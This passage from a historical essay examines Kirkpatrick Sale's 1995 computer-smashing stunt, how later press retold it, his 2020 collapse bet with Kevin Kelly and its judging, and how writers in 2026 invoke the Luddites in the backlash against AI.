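The plural "computers" may be accurate. Glendinning remembers a 1995 play in which Sale, as a Luddite, was supposed to take a hammer to a psychiatrist's computer. If the prop was a real computer and he hit it, he broke two computers within the year, which is still too few to justify "routinely".

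Katz probably inflated one event, or at most two, into a habit. Sale did speak at colleges. He debated Levy at the New Jersey Institute of Technology while promoting his book, and The Cornell Daily Sun (2003) covered a lecture he gave at the invitation of the Green Party. But web searches turn up no report of a broken computer at any college, though student newspapers like to print such stories. When Chepesiuk asked him in 1996 why he had publicly smashed "a computer", Sale answered as though he had done it once.

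### A sledgehammer at City Hall

*The sledgehammer approach* (2004), a light-hearted Tes column for British teachers, places the smashing at New York's City Hall, the seat of the mayor and council. A town hall in Britain is usually where the local council sits, so the writer may have replaced "Town Hall" with what looked like the American equivalent. The error makes the smashing look like a protest to the government. The column also says that Sale brought the computer and the hammer on stage himself, a point Sale had left open with Kelly, and counts him among American academics.

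The column takes its description of the blows almost word for word from Kelly's interview but leaves out the biosphere. In this version Sale had four minutes to explain how he felt about "ict", the British schools' abbreviation for information and communications technology. The column appeared the week before a London trade show for classroom computing. It goes on to describe office workers who swear at frozen screens, a man in Colorado who shot his computer five times and hung it on the wall with his hunting trophies, and people in San Francisco who threw theirs off a bridge at the urging of a radio station. Alongside them Sale looks like another exasperated user, although he objected to computers because they worked so well.

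### The Kelly bet

The bet with Kelly probably did more than the sledgehammer to keep Sale's name in print. In *the two bets*, a 2023 essay on the early years of Wired, Karpf traced the idea to a wager that Kelly had long admired. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would not rise in price over ten years, after adjusting for inflation, and in 1990 he collected $576.07. Economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in 63 per cent of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, so the timing of the bet helped Simon a good deal.

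In "2020", his 2019 CounterPunch account of the interview, Sale recalled that he had given "absolutely no thought" to when the collapse would come. When Kelly pressed him, he blurted out 2020, the date in their bet, because it had a "nice familiar ophthalmological ring" and seemed far away.

Sale then named three conditions, which Kelly quotes. First, an economic collapse many times worse than the Depression would leave the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless. Second, the poor would rise up within rich societies, and poor nations against rich ones. Third, there would be environmental catastrophes on a significant scale. As examples, Sale predicted that the ozone hole would make Australia unlivable and that new diseases from cleared forests would do the same to most of Africa. Kelly summed this up as "a convergence of three disasters" and bet $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not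 even close" to it.

Kelly produced a cheque at once, and Sale concluded that Kelly had planned the challenge from the start. A thousand dollars was about all Sale had in his account. He reasoned that if he was right, nobody would be winning bets in 2020, and if he was wrong, the dollar would not be worth much anyway. His cheque was dated 6 March 2020, which suggests that they met on 6 March 1995. Kelly said that, money aside, he really hoped he was right. "I hope you are right, too," Sale replied. Bill Patrick, an editor who had worked on both men's books, held the cheques, and as the date approached they asked him to judge the bet as well.

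Traders on the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction market, for a time gave Sale about a one in four chance of winning the bet. Kelly told Karpf for a 2018 article that Sale was "obviously losing", and that someone should make sure his cheque was still good.

By November 2019 Sale had written a book on the evidence and was looking for a publisher. In the CounterPunch essay he listed record temperatures, 65 countries at war, 76 states in some stage of collapse and a global debt of $247 trillion. He admitted that the collapse had not come and that he could not guarantee it within the next twelve months. He remembered forecasting global warming and melting ice in 1995, but neither is among the conditions Kelly quotes. He had talked about global warming to Chepesiuk in 1996, so he may have merged two forecasts. The merged version was closer to what had since happened.

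In that essay, Sale told the story of the book, the interview and the bet but left out the sledgehammer. He was writing three years before the release of ChatGPT and did not discuss AI. He repeated his 1995 charge against modern technology.

Patrick judged the bet on 31 December 2020, taking each of Sale's three predicted disasters in turn. He sided with Sale on the environment, because of the fires, floods, melting ice and record heat, and with Kelly on the economy, because the main currencies were sound and the Dow Jones share index had recently reached 30,000. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale. He then reasoned that "convergence" required all three disasters to happen and that Sale had therefore lost, though he called the result "a squeaker".

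The ruling is right about Sale's forecast and generous to Kelly's. No major currency had become worthless, and people were living in Australia and Africa, so Sale's conditions had not been met. But Kelly had also bet that the world would be "not even close" to them. Patrick thought it was at least close to environmental disaster and would not say that it was far from class war, so a narrow win for Kelly did not fit the terms of his bet. In the defence he wrote for Patrick, Kelly said "close" was a poor choice of word because it was completely arbitrary, and he granted that the environmental forecast was half true. His best argument was about Covid-19, which he considered Sale's strongest evidence. Billions of people had changed their behaviour while much of the economy kept running, and scientists had found remedies in under a year. Kelly thought this showed how well civilisation was working.

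Karpf would instead have judged the bet by whether the world had moved towards Sale's pessimism or Kelly's optimism. He thought inequality, instability and environmental damage had all got worse since 1995. Kelly could have pointed to the growth of the middle class in poorer countries. In any case, Sale had bet on collapse, a much stronger claim than decline.

Sale at first refused to accept the result and did not pay. Kelly offered him double or nothing, $2,000 on the state of the world in 2045, and reported that Sale did not take it up. According to Karpf, Sale took a year to admit defeat and then agreed to send a cheque to the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking and that Kelly helps to run. Karpf gives no amount, but the online biography that has Sale opening his appearances with a smashed computer gives it as $2,000. Sale may have decided to double the stake,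 or someone may have confused the payment with Kelly's offer. The biography cites Levy's article, which came out five days after the ruling and could have reported a change of mind a year later only if Wired had updated it. Neither account confirms that the money arrived.

### Levy's article

Levy's article on the ruling, which Wired published on 5 January 2021, brought the sledgehammer story to a large readership again. Levy had talked to Sale, Kelly and Patrick, so Sale, then 83, may have told him the make of the computer and the weight of the hammer, or Levy may have remembered them from the time of their debate.

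The new context mattered more than the new details. Wired's readers first read about the smashing in 1995 as a stunt by an author whose forecast nobody could yet check, but in 2021 they read about it alongside the news that the forecast had failed and that Sale would not pay his bet on it.

There is little sign of an effect on later writers. Karpf quoted Levy's article at length in 2023, and had read Kelly's original interview closely enough to count its words, but he did not mention the smashing. He was more interested in why Wired had given one book a 3,500-word attack and a 5,500-word hostile interview, more critical coverage than it gave any other book in thirty years. He compared this to going on nuclear alert over a flock of seagulls. He concluded that Sale "has faded into deserved obscurity". Karpf had spent his youth in the environmental movement and remembered people like Sale as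 well-meaning and impossible to work with.

### The Luddites in writing on AI

By 2026 politicians were again using the word "Luddite" as an insult or denying that it applied to them. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building data centres for AI, The Washington Post's editorial page wrote that such a ban "would make the Luddites look good". Sanders said he was not a Luddite. Salon reported that in May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy also said he was not one, after advising graduating students to resist efficiency. Others gladly adopted the name. Students founded Luddite clubs, and activists in New York organised a "Summer of Ludd", a series of events free of social media.

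There is little sign that writers on the AI backlash keep citing Sale, though a man who took a sledgehammer to a computer in midtown Manhattan seems an obvious reference. Three articles from 2026 explained the Luddites at length to readers worried about AI without naming Sale or mentioning the smashing: Nichols's *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, NPR's *Get with the times* (June) and Open Culture's *Rage Against the Machines* (September).

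Three articles are a small sample, but Nichols's omission is striking because he was writing in The Nation, which had listed Sale as a contributing editor and published his lessons from the Luddites in 1995. Nichols noted that activists since the 1950s had looked to the Luddites when new technologies, "from nuclear weapons to the Internet", upended their lives. He did not use Sale as an example, though Sale is an obvious one.

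Writers on resistance to technology also have more dramatic examples than Sale's two blows to a computer on a stage, including arson and a police bombing. RealClearBooks' *The Age-Old Urge to Destroy Technology* (2026) starts with the Luddites, the Parisians who smashed thousands of street lanterns in 1830, and CLODO, which burned data cards and programs at Philips in 1980. Dekeyser's *Techno-negative* (2026), a long history of people refusing machines, prompted that essay. Dekeyser's own essay *“Technophobe!” A Short History of An Insult* begins in 1985, when Philadelphia police bombed MOVE, a collective that rejected technology-centred life, and killed eleven people.

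Most of the writers on AI cite the Luddites to make an argument about work, and Sale is of little use to them because he attacked a computer for the sake of nature. They rely mainly on Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who published a history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*, in 2023. Merchant told NPR that the real Luddites opposed "technology being used to exploit people". Nichols quotes the film-maker Alex Winter, who wrote after the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 that the Luddites were "a pro-labor movement". This argument is directly relevant to readers who fear for their jobs, and in a February 2026 poll that Nichols cites, 63 per cent of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs.

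The artist Molly Crabapple, whom Nichols quotes too, blamed bosses for the stereotype of the Luddite as a stupid worker who smashes machines. Sale would also be an embarrassing example for a writer trying to clear Sanders of that charge, because he smashed a computer, remarked on how good it felt and thought the world might be better off without the bicycle. Nichols wrote that the Luddites' decision to destroy machines "arguably has scant relevance" today.

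Sale's later politics may be a further obstacle, though this is a guess. From 2004 he directed the Middlebury Institute, which promotes secession from the United States. The League of the South, which the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as a hate group, co-sponsored the institute's 2007 convention. Sale dismissed the charge, saying the centre called everybody racists. He remained hostile to computers, which he called "the devil's work" in the same period.

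### Two readings of the Luddites

Good evidence supports the labour reading. Nottingham's knitters began by appealing peacefully to their employers through letters in the local newspapers, and took up hammers when that failed. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called the method "collective bargaining by riot". Long before the AI boom, Conniff (2011) made much the same point in Smithsonian magazine, writing in *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that technology "wasn't really the enemy".

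Steven Jones, a professor of digital humanities, applied this reading to the neo-Luddites. His *Against Technology* (2006) set out to explain how a collective movement of workers came to stand for an individual's conviction. In BackStory's *The Terror of Technology*, a radio conversation about the Unabomber, Jones objected, much as Mokyr had, to environmental activists who claimed the original Luddites as forerunners. He also argued that neo-Luddites treated technology as an abstract force outside human control, which drew attention away from who controls a particular system and who gains from it. Jones did not mention Sale in that conversation, but the criticism fits him well, since Sale's "technosphere" is such an abstraction and he swung his hammer alone, not as part of a collective movement.

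Sale's reading also has support. A book review in American Scientist credits him with championing the view that the Luddites fought for a traditional way of life against mechanisation and large-scale manufacturing. Even writers who prefer the labour reading give evidence for this. Merchant described to NPR how the clothmakers had organised their own days, working with their families, singing and breaking off for a trip to the garden. A union contract with better pay would not have restored that way of working. Nichols, though interested in labour, came close to Sale's view when he wrote that "a longing to remain human in a machine age" defined the Luddites' resistance.

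The labour reading can also make the Luddites sound more like a movement of all workers than they were. Open Culture quotes a University of Cambridge account that describes them as a relatively "elite" group whose long apprenticeships left them feeling "that they were owed a living". Their complaint was still about work, but it was narrower than opposition to exploitation in general. On balance, the labour reading is better than Sale's at explaining which machines the Luddites broke, though not why some of them cared so much.

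Some people object to AI for reasons other than jobs. The students who give up smartphones are closer to what Jones called "lifestyle Luddism" than to a trade union. In June 2026 hundreds of people attended a planning board meeting in western New York about a data centre proposed for the site of a closed coke plant. According to Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence*, they spoke about the pollution the plant had left behind and condemned the project as a return to the problems of past industries. Their complaint was close to the one Sale made in his ninety seconds at Town Hall, and they made it to a board that had a say in whether the data centre would be built.
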